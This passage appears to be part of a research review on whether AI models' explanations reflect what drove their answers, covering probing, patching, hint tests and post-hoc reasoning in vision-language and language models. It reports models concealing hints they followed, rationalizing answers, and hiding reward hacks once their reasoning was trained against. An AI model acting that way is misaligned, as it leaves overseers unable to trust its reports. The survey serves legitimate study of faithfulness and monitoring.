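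Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, looked for visual evidence in a model's activations by reconstructing the image from them. They used pictures of animals edited to have the wrong number of legs. The three models they tested almost never counted the legs correctly. They trained an image generator to reconstruct ordinary photographs from the last-layer vectors at the image positions, then gave it the vectors for the edited pictures. Human judges found the edited number of legs in 93.4% to 97.8% of the reconstructions. The generator had never seen such animals in training, so it probably did not invent the extra legs.

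Li and colleagues conclude that the models perceive the evidence but fail to use it. Their study shows that the detail survived processing, but not that a representation of "five" was available when the model chose "four". A picture of a five-legged horse can survive in the activations even if nothing in the model counted the legs, and in this study the judges counted them. The reconstruction also uses the last layer's vectors at the image positions, which the model does not use again, as with the last-layer maps in *SPD-Faith Bench*.

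### Does more attention to the object repair the answer?

Veikherman and colleagues call an error a "utilization failure" whenever the model encoded the evidence but gave the wrong answer. This includes cases in which the evidence pushed the answer towards "red" but something else pushed it harder towards "green". The model used the evidence in these cases, in the sense that changing it would have made a difference. The probe can't distinguish them from cases in which the evidence had no effect.

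The researchers also added 2 to the attention scores from question words to patches of the object, at every layer and head. This multiplies the attention to those patches by about 7.4 before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. The change corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the other errors, but it made 4.7% of the previously right answers wrong.

The difference suggests that the probe detects something relevant to whether an answer can be corrected. It doesn't show that the object's colour had no effect on the original answer, because extra attention could also strengthen evidence that already had some effect. The errors with detectable evidence may also involve larger or clearer objects, which would make them easier to correct by almost any method. A matched control would raise attention to another part of the image by the same amount. About three-quarters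 of the errors with detectable evidence stayed wrong, so too little attention to the object is at best part of the explanation.

### Middle layers that favour "yes"

Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, tested directly whether an encoded answer affects the output. The main questions came from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in an image, such as "Is there a chair in the image?". For each of three models, Zhang took 200 wrong answers and applied the logit lens at the last position of the prompt. Zhang counted an error as encoding the right answer if that answer ranked first in at least one of a range of middle layers. By this measure, the right answer was encoded in 74.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's errors, 91.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's and 68.5% of InternVL3-8B's.

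Zhang reports that 95% to 100% of wrong "no" answers counted as encoding the right answer, but under 5% of wrong "yes" answers did. The rest of this paragraph is this report's analysis, not Zhang's. When the model wrongly answers "no", the right answer is "yes". If the middle layers ranked "yes" first for every question, whatever the image showed, every wrong "no" would count as encoding the right answer and no wrong "yes" would. The result would look like hidden knowledge even though the layers contained no information about the image.

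The appendix gives enough figures to check how much this explanation accounts for. The last column of the table shows the share of errors that would count as encoding the right answer if the middle layers always favoured "yes".

| Model | Wrong "no" answers | Wrong "yes" answers | Reported share encoding the right answer | Share expected from a constant "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 148 | 52 | 74.5% | 74% |
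| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 158 | 42 | 91.0% | 79% |
| InternVL3-8B | 84 | 116 | 68.5% | 42% |

A constant "yes" accounts for all but one of the 149 errors in question for LLaVA and most of Qwen's, but leaves many of InternVL3's unexplained. The appendix also contradicts the figure of under 5%. It lists 18 of Qwen's 42 wrong "yes" answers, and 16 of InternVL3's 116, as encoding the right answer. Even those counts are too low to produce the reported totals. To reach 91.0%, at least 24 of Qwen's wrong "yes" answers must have been counted as encoding the right answer.

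So a fixed preference for "yes" can't explain all the cases in Qwen and InternVL3. The remaining cases may reflect information about the image, but the count is generous because the right answer has to rank first in only one layer, out of 12 for Qwen and 21 for InternVL3. If the ranking of "yes" and "no" varies from layer to layer, both answers can qualify for the same question. Zhang's method therefore needs to be run on the wrong answer too, and on questions that the model correctly answered "no". If the middle layers also rank "yes" first for those questions, that ranking is weak evidence about what is in the picture.

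One of Zhang's interventions fits the simpler explanation. It adds the scores from a middle layer of LLaVA to the final scores, to bring back the answer that had supposedly been lost. This changed 128 of 149 wrong "no" answers to "yes" but none of 51 wrong "yes" answers to "no". (These counts differ slightly from the table's because they come from a separate run.) A stronger version of the intervention corrected every wrong "no" but still no wrong "yes". Adding a constant to the score for "yes" would produce the same pattern. It would also turn some correct "no" answers into errors, and Zhang acknowledges that applying a single intervention to the whole benchmark does not raise accuracy.

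LLaVA's constant preference resembles that of the small model that answered YES to every logic problem, except that LLaVA's appears in its middle layers and partly disappears by the end. Neither model's fixed bias amounts to knowledge of a particular answer.

### A patching test with the wrong donors

Zhang's main conclusion is that the encoded answer has no causal effect on the output. The supporting experiments took a run that had ended in an error and replaced some of its activations with those from a donor run. A patch counted as a success only if it changed the wrong answer to the right one. Patches of whole layers did this in none of 50 pairs for LLaVA, none of 44 for Qwen, and at most one of 50 at any layer and position for InternVL3.

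To see why this result is uninformative, consider which runs could serve as donors. Zhang required the model to have answered the donor's question correctly, and the donor's right answer to differ from the right answer in the error run. On a yes/no task, this has an odd consequence:

| | Right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Run with the error | yes | no |
| Donor run | no | no |

The donor always has the answer that the model already gave. If the only options were red and green lights, for example, the patch would copy activations from a green light that the model correctly called green into its run on a red light that it wrongly called green. There is no reason to expect this to change the answer to "red". If the middle layers did encode the right answer and this affected the output, the patch would replace that encoding with one of the wrong answer and reinforce the error. We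 should therefore expect no flips whether or not the encoded answer matters.

This objection is also not in the paper, and it applies to the procedure as the paper describes it. Zhang sensibly chose these donors to prevent a donor with the right answer from simply transferring its answer to the other run. It would be better to avoid this problem by removing the supposed encoding of "yes" from the error run and recording the margin between "yes" and "no". If the encoded answer had any influence, the margin should move further towards "no", even though the answer stays the same.

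The paper also reports that patching individual attention heads in Qwen flipped no answers in 12,600 attempts. But it lists 21 layers, 3 positions, 32 heads and 50 pairs, which would make 100,800 attempts, and the range of middle layers it gives for Qwen contains only 12. In one place, the appendix reports both that no head flipped any answer and that one combination flipped one answer in 50. The size of the test is therefore unclear, but a larger test with the same donors would not have been more informative.

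The one exception was head 2 in layer 20 of InternVL3, where patching corrected 26% of the errors in one sample and 32% in another. Zhang takes this as a sign that the method can find causal heads. But replacing the head's output with random numbers of the same size also corrected 14%, and replacing it with zeros corrected 10%. The patch's advantage over random numbers was not statistically clear ($p = 0.056$). The head's output also did not resemble "yes" or "no" when read with the logit lens. The result is good evidence that disturbing this head can change an answer, but it doesn't connect the head to the supposedly encoded right answer.

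Zhang cautions that calling an error "encoded but disconnected" is not a claim that the middle layers "know" the answer, and that a finer-grained patching method could reopen the causal question. Both cautions are right, but the choice of donors is a more basic problem than how fine the patches are.

### Blank images and "split beliefs"

In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) replaced the image with a black rectangle and observed how nine models responded to the question, rather than looking for the right answer inside the model. A model that names the colour of a traffic light in a blank image has made it up. Hong and Quan wanted to know whether the model had also detected that the image was blank.

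The researchers first tested whether the model had registered that the image was blank. They counted the blank as registered if blanking the image raised the typical probability per token of a sentence such as "The image is completely black" by a factor of at least about 4.5. They then measured how much the blank image changed the model's probabilities for the words of its response. Finally, they checked whether the model gave an answer or refused to.

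They also trained linear probes on the activations to tell blank images from real ones. In every model, the best layer reached an accuracy of at least 0.99, and in eight of the nine, the first layer reached 0.996. A probe trained on random labels performed no better than chance, so the probes could not simply separate any two groups of examples. But the task is still very easy, because a black rectangle differs from a photograph in almost every pixel. A probe might be able to tell them apart even from an untrained network's activations.

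The first versions of the paper reported "visual sycophancy" in 75.9% of 9,000 model-question pairs, meaning that the model registered the blank image but made up an answer anyway, and called the underlying pattern "split beliefs". The current version reports 28.1%.

| Category | What happens with a blank image | First versions | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | The blank does not register | 5.6% | 5.6% |
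| Language shortcut | It registers but changes the probabilities little | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| Visual sycophancy | It registers and changes the probabilities, but the model commits to an answer | 75.9% | 28.1% |
| Robust refusal | It registers and changes the probabilities, and the model refuses | 0.0% | 47.8% |

The original test compared the probability of the model's response with that of a fixed refusal, such as "The image is completely black", and counted the response as made up if it was more probable. But a model's own wording is nearly always more probable than a sentence someone else wrote, even if both mean the same thing. The test would therefore have counted a reply that the image was completely black and contained no visible content as made up, and it misclassified 4,299 refusals this way. Qwen3-VL-32B made up an answer for only 1.1% of blank images, yet the original test classified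 98.9% of its pairs as sycophantic.

Hong and Quan did not rerun any experiments. They recalculated the shares from what each model had answered, using a language model as judge. They withdrew the claims that visual sycophancy dominates and that refusal has disappeared. More accurate models are now less sycophantic, the reverse of the earlier result. Models differ greatly, with Pixtral-12B in the sycophantic category for 71.8% of questions and Qwen3-VL-32B for 0.9%.

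Hong and Quan still claim that in more than a quarter of cases the model registers the blank image, and that the image affects the output but doesn't stop the model from making up an answer. People who read 25 of these responses saw no sign in 20 of them that anything was wrong with the image. Hong and Quan no longer claim that the probes show the model preserving and ignoring evidence relevant to the question, and they say the probes don't test whether the model uses the signal. They also say that "sycophancy" here doesn't mean seeking approval, since no user was pressuring the model.

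Even the corrected category is weak evidence of lying. Making "The image is completely black" more probable isn't the same as representing the eventual answer as false. Some questions also have a sensible answer without an image because the answer is usually the same, and Hong and Quan count such answers as commitments.

The "language shortcut" category may be more useful to someone accusing a model of rationalizing. If a model's response hardly depends on the photograph, an explanation that cites details in the photograph probably doesn't describe what produced the response. This would support claim 4, that the stated reasons did not bring about the answer. But the label is too loose to establish this. In 505 of the 1,672 pairs, the model refused to answer when given the blank image, so the image had evidently made some difference. The category's size also ranges from 7.0% to 47.7% depending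 on the threshold. An accuser would need to show that the answer and the explanation both stay the same when the relevant part of the image is removed.

### When the image conflicts with prior knowledge

In the studies discussed so far, it is unclear what competed with the visual evidence. Other researchers make the competition explicit by using images that contradict general knowledge, such as the five-legged horse. The image supports the answer "five", while the model's general knowledge of horses supports "four".

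Models sometimes favour an image over prior knowledge. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tested five models by showing them images and asking them to answer from what they already knew. Their accuracy was 86% to 96% when the image agreed with that knowledge and 17.7% to 55.7% when it conflicted, because the models tended to report what the image showed. In these errors, the answer from memory was available but not given. Li and colleagues describe the same failure in a model that was shown a watermelon with a red rind and told to ignore the image, but still gave the colour as red. Distrust of visual evidence alone would not explain this failure.

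Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, found a small set of attention heads that mediate conflicts between an image and a model's prior knowledge. They used the logits to identify heads that favoured one source or the other, and by intervening on those heads they could push the model towards either answer. Because the interventions changed the answer, they are better evidence of what the model uses than the attention maps Liu and colleagues took from models that attended to the right part of the image but answered wrongly.

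Li and colleagues went further and controlled the conflict with a single direction. They replaced the part of an activation that lies along a direction $u$ of length 1 with a fixed amount:

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u$$

One value of $c$ made the model follow the image and another made it follow its prior knowledge. The researchers found the direction $u$ in models they had fine-tuned to obey the instructions "Consider only the image" and "Ignore the image", because the original models obeyed both too rarely. The direction still gave better control when applied to the original models, even without an instruction in the prompt.

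These interventions show that changes at certain places in the model can determine which source its answer follows. They are more relevant to claim 2, that something unmentioned caused the answer, than a probe that only finds "five" or "red". But, like other steering results, they don't show what determined the answer in an ordinary run. The direction may also have had a smaller role in the original models than in those fine-tuned to follow the instructions.

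### Outweighed evidence

A model that encodes "red" and answers "green" may be adding up conflicting evidence rather than ignoring the light or concealing it. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested this possibility on 2,765 questions in which a text passage and an image supported different answers. In one, the passage described a grey sky and the photograph showed a blue one. They blurred the images and replaced words in the passages to varying degrees, and measured how strongly four models preferred one answer over the other.

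They predicted this preference with the formula

$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

Here $s$ is positive if the model prefers the answer in the passage and negative if it prefers the one in the image. The prior $\pi_0$ is the model's preference when it sees only the question. The evidence $e_T$ is how much the passage alone shifts that preference, and $e_V$ is how much the image alone shifts it. The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ allow one source to have more influence than the other. Barua and colleagues fitted the weights to cases in which at most one source was degraded, then predicted new cases, including some in which both were degraded.

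The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation in preferences for three of the models and 69% for Gemma 3. A rule that uses only the more confident source did much worse. The weights were fitted with blurred images and scrambled passages, but they worked almost as well when the researchers blacked out parts of the image and weakened the passages in other ways.

Suppose the user's remark about the moving cars is the text, and that it shifts the traffic-light model towards "green" by 4. The red lamp shifts it towards "red" by 2. If the prior is zero and the model gives the text a weight of 0.65 and the image a weight of 1, then

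$$s = 0.65 \times 4 + 1 \times (-2) + 0 = 0.6$$

The model answers "green" with a probability of about 65%, although it gives more weight to visual evidence. Without the lamp, $s$ would be 2.6 and the probability about 93%, so the red light had a considerable effect but didn't change the answer. Barua and colleagues found the same combination in Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V. Both models gave visual evidence more weight in every dataset, but the passages supplied stronger evidence on average because they stated the answer outright.

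This explains much of what the other studies report without assuming that the model is concealing anything. It predicts that a probe will often find the right answer when a model is wrong, and that extra attention to the object will correct some of those errors. It also fits the finding that steering can shift the balance either way. But Barua and colleagues studied conflicts between an image and a passage, mostly by comparing the probabilities of two given answers. They did not vary prior knowledge independently or examine the models' activations. It is still untested whether the same formula describes a model that gives the wrong answer about a traffic light with no misleading text in the prompt.

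The possibilities make different predictions about what happens if a researcher changes the internal representation of the light from red to green:

| Role of "red" in the answer "green" | Effect of the change on the margin in favour of "green" |
|---|---|
| Unused | None |
| Used but outweighed | It rises |
| Used in order to avoid the true answer | It falls |

In the worked example, the change would raise the image's contribution from −2 to 2 and $s$ from 0.6 to 4.6. The answer would still be "green", so a researcher who counted only changed answers would wrongly conclude that the model had not used the colour.

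The remark about the cars made the evidence for "green" outweigh the evidence for "red", so an explanation that mentions only the lower lamp leaves out a cause of the answer. The outweighed evidence for "red" is not itself a hidden cause of "green".

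## Hints that the explanation leaves out

Finding "red" inside a model that answered "green" does not show what produced "green". In a *hint test*, researchers therefore supply a cause themselves. They ask a model the same question with and without a cue that favours one answer, then check whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the cue.

### Causal evidence without looking inside

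Suppose a model answers A to a multiple-choice question. When a researcher adds a note that a Stanford professor favours B, the model answers B and gives several reasons, but doesn't mention the professor. Only the note differs between the two runs, so it must have changed the answer. This supports claim 2, that something the explanation leaves out caused the answer. Reading the explanation is enough to check claim 3, that it omits or contradicts that cause.

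The test comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). Some of its cues were less obvious than a professor's opinion. One was a set of example questions, placed at the start of the prompt, whose correct answer was always the first option. Such cues could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning, much as the memorised word pairs influenced Nisbett and Wilson's students.

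Models often pick words partly at random, so some answers would change even without a hint. Suppose a researcher asks 100 questions with four options each, and the hint always favours an option the model did not choose at first. If 30 answers change to the hinted option and 4 change to the two other options, an average of 2 each, then about 2 of the 30 probably changed by chance.

The test, like deleting the user's remark about the cars, does not establish claim 4, that the stated reasons did not bring about the answer. The hint may have led the model to those reasons, which then led it to the answer.

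### How often reasoning models mention a hint

In 2025, Anthropic applied the test to its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, two models trained to reason at length before answering. Some hints were neutral, such as the professor's opinion or invented metadata that contained the answer. Others were statements that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer and could decide whether to use it.

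When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude mentioned it in its chain of thought 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was substantially longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models did not leave it out to save space.

The researchers then trained Claude on hard mathematics and programming problems, hoping it would rely more on its written reasoning and report hints more often. Claude mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a different experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2%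 of the time. Instead, they often argued that the wrong answer was right.

Anthropic acknowledges that these multiple-choice tests were contrived and that the questions may have been too easy to require written reasoning. A model that has to work through a problem in text may be less able to leave out what it relied on.

The rates also depend on how researchers decide whether an explanation mentions a hint. One kind of hint in *Lie to Me* (2026) tests whether models defer to others' opinions. Explanations acknowledged this kind of hint 53.9% of the time when a Claude Sonnet model judged them and 97.3% of the time under another scoring procedure. For hints that exploit a model's tendency to stay consistent with an earlier answer, the rates were 35.5% and 68.6%. Differences this large make it hard to compare studies that use different judges.

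### Cues in images

*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) extended the test to vision-language models, using 100 questions about which of two marked objects was closer to the camera. Each cue came in two versions, one favouring the correct answer and one the wrong answer. Text cues included a hint, asterisks around an option and the order of the options. Image cues included a hint written on the picture, a thicker box around one object and the objects' left-right position.

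The researchers examined explanations only when a model answered the first version correctly and the second wrongly. Models mentioned image cues less often than the corresponding text cues, and hardly ever mentioned box thickness or left-right position. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason mentioned cues much more often than other models, which almost never did.

This design shows that the cue mattered, but not always which of the two answers it changed. If a model would have answered wrongly without any cue, the helpful cue corrected it and the misleading cue made no difference, so leaving the misleading cue out of the explanation for the wrong answer hides nothing. For cues that can be removed, a third run without the cue would show which answer changed.

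Some explanations did not support the answer. One model described a refrigerator as smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Balasubramanian and colleagues call such reasoning *inconsistent* and distinguish it from rationalization, which supports the answer it accompanies. A reader can take such an abrupt switch as a sign that something unmentioned affected the answer. But these switches were less common with image cues, which the models were also less likely to mention.

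Models may tend to mention causes that seem reasonable. When models classified birds as land or water birds, all of them cited the background as a reason at significant rates. When they judged whether celebrities had blond hair, none cited gender as a reason, although many mentioned it. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people explain their choices by citing plausible causes. It remains a hypothesis for models because the experiments did not vary how reasonable a cue seemed while holding all else constant.

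### Mentioning one cue and omitting another

In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that mention cues more often are also better at resisting them. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colours of polygons and kept 50 scenes that it got right without a cue. They then added marks suggesting a wrong answer to the images, and in another run also included a text hint for the same answer.

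| Cues | Followed the cue | Followed it without mentioning any cue |
|---|---|---|
| Marks in the image | 44 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Marks and text | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

With the text hint, the model made more errors, but its explanations mentioned a cue much more often. In 35 of the 49 errors, however, the explanation mentioned only the text. The marks alone had misled the model in 44 scenes, so an explanation that named the text could still leave out a cue that would have produced the same answer.

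Some current commercial models also follow cues without mentioning them. With both kinds of cue present, GPT-6 Luna chose the endorsed wrong answer to 19 of 22 questions about artistic style and visual similarity and never mentioned a cue. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed the cues in 20 of 42 polygon scenes and mentioned at least one every time. The samples are small and the tasks differ, so these results don't show which model is more likely to mention the cues it follows.

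### Training that discourages disclosure

Training can also cause a model not to mention a shortcut. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model, discusses a small run that applied training directly to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were *reward hacks*, ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended.

According to the passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, open discussion of hacking, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61% over the run. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of hacking in the solutions themselves increased by 26%. In a comparable run that did not expose the reasoning to training in this way, open discussion stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, although the affected run was small and did not produce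 a released model.

The 61% drop may partly reflect the model using fewer hacking-related terms when it did discuss a hack, so it does not mean that the model admitted 61% fewer hacks. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the signs of hacking did, there would be 1,260 hacks at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459, while discussed hacks would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Much of the drop would then come from the model using fewer of these terms per discussed hack.

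Such training can also happen by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic trained against the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of training episodes.

Training applied to a model's written reasoning can teach the model to leave out the shortcuts it takes. An explanation that mentions no shortcuts is then weaker evidence that the model took none. Such an omission does not show that the model meant to mislead anyone, because training could make certain words less likely without giving the model any representation of a reader to deceive.

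### Predicting the influence of a hint from activations

In the experiments described so far, researchers could show that a hint mattered by removing it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, asked whether a probe can detect a hint's influence from a single run. They tested three language models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They sorted the responses by comparing runs with and without a hint. If the hint favours B, the main categories are:

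| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Motivated |
| A | A | Resistant |
| B | B | Aligned |

In both motivated and aligned cases, the model gives the hinted answer, and its explanation may look the same. For hints that cited an expert or appeared in metadata, explanations that contained words such as "hint" or "expert" were excluded. This filter was not applied to the third kind of hint, which inserted the suggested answer as if the model had already given it.

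In a preliminary experiment, a probe trained on the activation at the end of the reasoning identified the hinted option more than 86% of the time in every setting, for both Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Guessing would be right at most 25% of the time. The probe was also accurate when the model had not followed the hint, so a probe can decode a cue that did not determine the answer.

A non-linear probe called a recursive feature machine, which repeatedly adjusts how much weight it gives to different directions in the activations, was trained to detect motivated answers. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probe separated motivated cases from all others with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82. When separating motivated cases from aligned ones only, this early probe did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small language model that read the prompt, the full reasoning and the answer. A probe applied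 after the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, though only slightly for Llama-3.1-8B.

The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on thousands of labelled responses to the same kind of hint and question, while GPT-5 nano received only a description of the task. A larger model, or one trained on the same examples, might have detected more from the text. The results therefore don't establish that the activations contain evidence that no reader could find in the reasoning.

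The probe might also detect whether the hinted answer is *correct*, and not whether the hint influenced the model. Suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly without a hint, and the researcher hints at each option in turn. In aligned cases, the hinted answer is the one the model gave by itself, so it is correct 80% of the time. In motivated cases, the model has abandoned its original answer. If it switches equally readily in every case, the hinted answer is correct only when the original was wrong and the hint happened to pick the right one of the three remaining options:

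$$0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.07$$

A detector that knew only whether the hinted answer was correct would separate motivated from aligned cases with an AUROC of

$$\frac{0.93 + 0.80}{2} \approx 0.87$$

A probe might perform well by detecting whether the hinted answer is correct, without any information about what caused the model's answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that models may process correct and misleading hints differently, and say they do not know whether the features their probes use are causally involved. Testing the probe only on wrong hinted answers would show how much of its performance depends on correctness.

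Even a perfect probe of this kind would add no evidence for claim 2 when a researcher can delete the hint and ask again. It could be more useful when nobody knows which part of a prompt to delete, but it would then have to detect influences it was not trained on.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues took the activation from the point where Qwen2.5-VL was about to answer a cued question and inserted it into a text-only prompt. The probability of the wrong answer endorsed by the cue was on average 38.5 percentage points higher than when they inserted an activation from an uncued run. The increase occurred whether or not the explanation had mentioned the cue. The copied activation carried information about the answer, but the researchers caution that this does not establish that the model was aware of the cue.

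### Tracing a suggested answer backwards

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular responses. They approximated parts of the model with more interpretable features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and mapped which features contributed to which others. They then checked parts of the map by changing features in the original model.

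In one example, the model had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round down. The user said they had worked it out and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and that 5 times 0.8 is 4. The trace showed that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer, combining the 4 with the coming multiplication by 5 to get 0.8.

When the problem asked for the square root of 0.64 instead of the cosine, the model also wrote 0.8, but this time the trace showed it computing the number from the question. A reader who saw only "0.8" could not tell where it came from. A hint test that removes the user's suggestion could show that the suggestion affected the answer, but internal evidence from the trace also shows how the suggestion affected it.

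In another example, the model added 36 and 59. One route through the model estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

The traced method differs from the stated method, which supports claim 4 without any hint. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from human explanations and separately learned to perform it. If the model has no representation of its own method, the explanation is a confabulation. The trace does not prove that this representation is missing, because it covers how the model added the numbers and not everything the model represents about doing so.

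Traces are also incomplete. The interpretable features only approximate the original model, and Lindsey and colleagues say tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their examples show that a model can work backwards or misdescribe its method, but not how often this happens.

### Omission without rationalization

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to calling reasoning unfaithful just because it omits a hint. Any explanation in words leaves out most of the computation, so the omission may make it incomplete rather than false. They gave three small models hints as a professor's opinion, metadata or black squares that marked an option. In every setting, when a model switched to the hinted option, its reasoning failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time.

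They first asked whether the models would mention the hint if they tried again. With the professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B. They take this as a sign that much of the silence reflects incomplete explanations. But if each response has an independent chance $p$ of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in $k$ responses is

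$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

For $k = 16$, the chance of at least one mention reaches 90% when $p$ is only about 13%, so the model could leave out the professor in seven out of eight responses and still do well on this measure. For the other two models, the chance stayed below 50%, and for the metadata and black-squares hints, extra attempts hardly helped the small models. Zaman and Srivastava argue that random variation would have produced similar growth for every hint, but it would also give an almost flat curve for a hint whose mention rate is near zero. The result shows that Gemma can mention the professor, but it doesn't show that the explanations that leave the professor out are shortened versions of ones that don't.

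Their stronger evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, with the reasoning text as the intermediate state. They combined questions and reasoning from different runs and measured the probability of the hinted answer. The following numbers are invented:

| Question | Reasoning | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 0.10 |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 0.30 |
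| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 0.55 |

The hint's direct effect is $0.30 - 0.10 = 0.20$, and its indirect effect through the reasoning is $0.55 - 0.10 = 0.45$. The reasoning changes the answer even though the question doesn't contain the hint and the reasoning text never mentions it.

The indirect effect was above zero in all three small models on all three sets of questions when the hint was the professor's opinion. The direct effect was generally larger with metadata, which states the answer outright, while the indirect effect was generally larger with black squares. But in Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the reasoning made the hinted answer less probable when the hint was metadata.

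These results refute the idea that reasoning which omits a hint is always written for show. They don't establish that the *reasons* in the text brought about the answer, because the text may work mainly by naming the hinted option. Rahimiakbar and colleagues provide evidence that this can happen. They gave Qwen2.5-VL 50 questions about recoloured objects, kept the misleading cues in place, and replaced the start of its response with different texts:

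| Text supplied | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Its reasoning from the run with cues | 3 of 50 |
| Its reasoning from the run without cues | 30 of 50 |
| Only its answer from the run without cues | 38 of 50 |
| Its reasoning from the run without cues, with the answer removed | 1 of 50 |

The answer alone had a larger effect than the reasoning that led to it. Without the answer, the text contained little more than general remarks about how to approach the question, so the last row does not show that informative reasoning would have had no effect. But anyone who finds an indirect effect should check whether it remains when the text no longer names an answer.

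In the cosine example, the written 0.8 may well have helped produce the final 4, in which case the text had an indirect effect on the answer. But the model gave 0.8 as the value of the cosine after deriving it from the user's answer. The explanation of the final answer is therefore incomplete, and the step that gives the cosine is itself a rationalization.

To tell these cases apart, a researcher can change the reason the model states, and separately change the evidence the reason is supposed to rest on:

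| How the hint affects the answer | Changing the stated reason | Changing the evidence for it | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without involving the stated reason | The answer stays the same | The answer stays the same | Rationalization |
| By drawing attention to evidence that supports the hinted answer | The answer changes | The reason and the answer change | Omission only |
| By leading the model to invent a step that gives the hinted answer | The answer changes | The step stays the same | Omission, with a rationalized step |

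In the cosine problem, this means changing the number whose cosine the model has to find while keeping the user's answer at 4. A model that works backwards from that answer should still write 0.8.

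## Answers fixed before the reasoning is written

In the cosine example, Claude 3.5 Haiku took its answer from the user and wrote a calculation to fit. A model might also reach an answer by itself before it writes any reasoning. Its chain of thought could then be a defence of that answer, even though it appears first. Researchers call this *post-hoc reasoning* and have looked for it with probes, with steering and by interrupting the reasoning. These methods can show when an answer forms, but to call the explanation a rationalization, we also need to know whether the stated reasons helped to form the answer.

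### Predicting the answer from the prompt

The fullest case for post-hoc reasoning comes from Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They tested two Gemma 2 models and three Qwen 2.5 models, with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes/no question:

- whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as a man speaking into his iPhone at Iwo Jima
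- whether an action is socially acceptable
- whether a sentence about sport is plausible
- whether a conclusion follows from a few statements about order

Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:".

At that final colon, the model has read the question but written nothing. Cox and colleagues recorded the activation there for 500 questions per task. They averaged it separately over the questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and those it answered "no", and used the difference as a probe:

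$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The probes scored 500 new questions by how closely the activation pointed in the direction $w$. The table shows accuracy averaged across the five models and the range of the probes' AUROC.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | AUROC of the early probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78.4 | 79.6 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Social acceptability | 85.8 | 85.6 | 0.99–1.00 |
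| Sport | 72.2 | 81.5 | 0.81–0.96 |
| Logical deduction | 68.6 | 78.2 | 0.69–0.88 |

The probe did best on the two tasks where reasoning hardly affected accuracy. It did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, which suggests the models worked out many of those answers while writing.

The probe probably detects the model's own answer rather than the correct one. Qwen 2.5 7B got 87% of the anachronism questions right, so a probe that detected only the correct answer would have an AUROC of about 0.87 to 0.90 (if half the sentences contained an anachronism). The actual AUROC was 1.000, so the probe must have predicted the model's mistakes as well.

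### Removing or reversing the reasoning

Cox and colleagues then tested whether the answers depended on the written reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 correct responses and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. Separately, they had GPT-5 make small edits to the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table shows the share of answers that changed, as a range across models.

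| Task | Reasoning removed | Reasoning reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0–20% | 18–40% |

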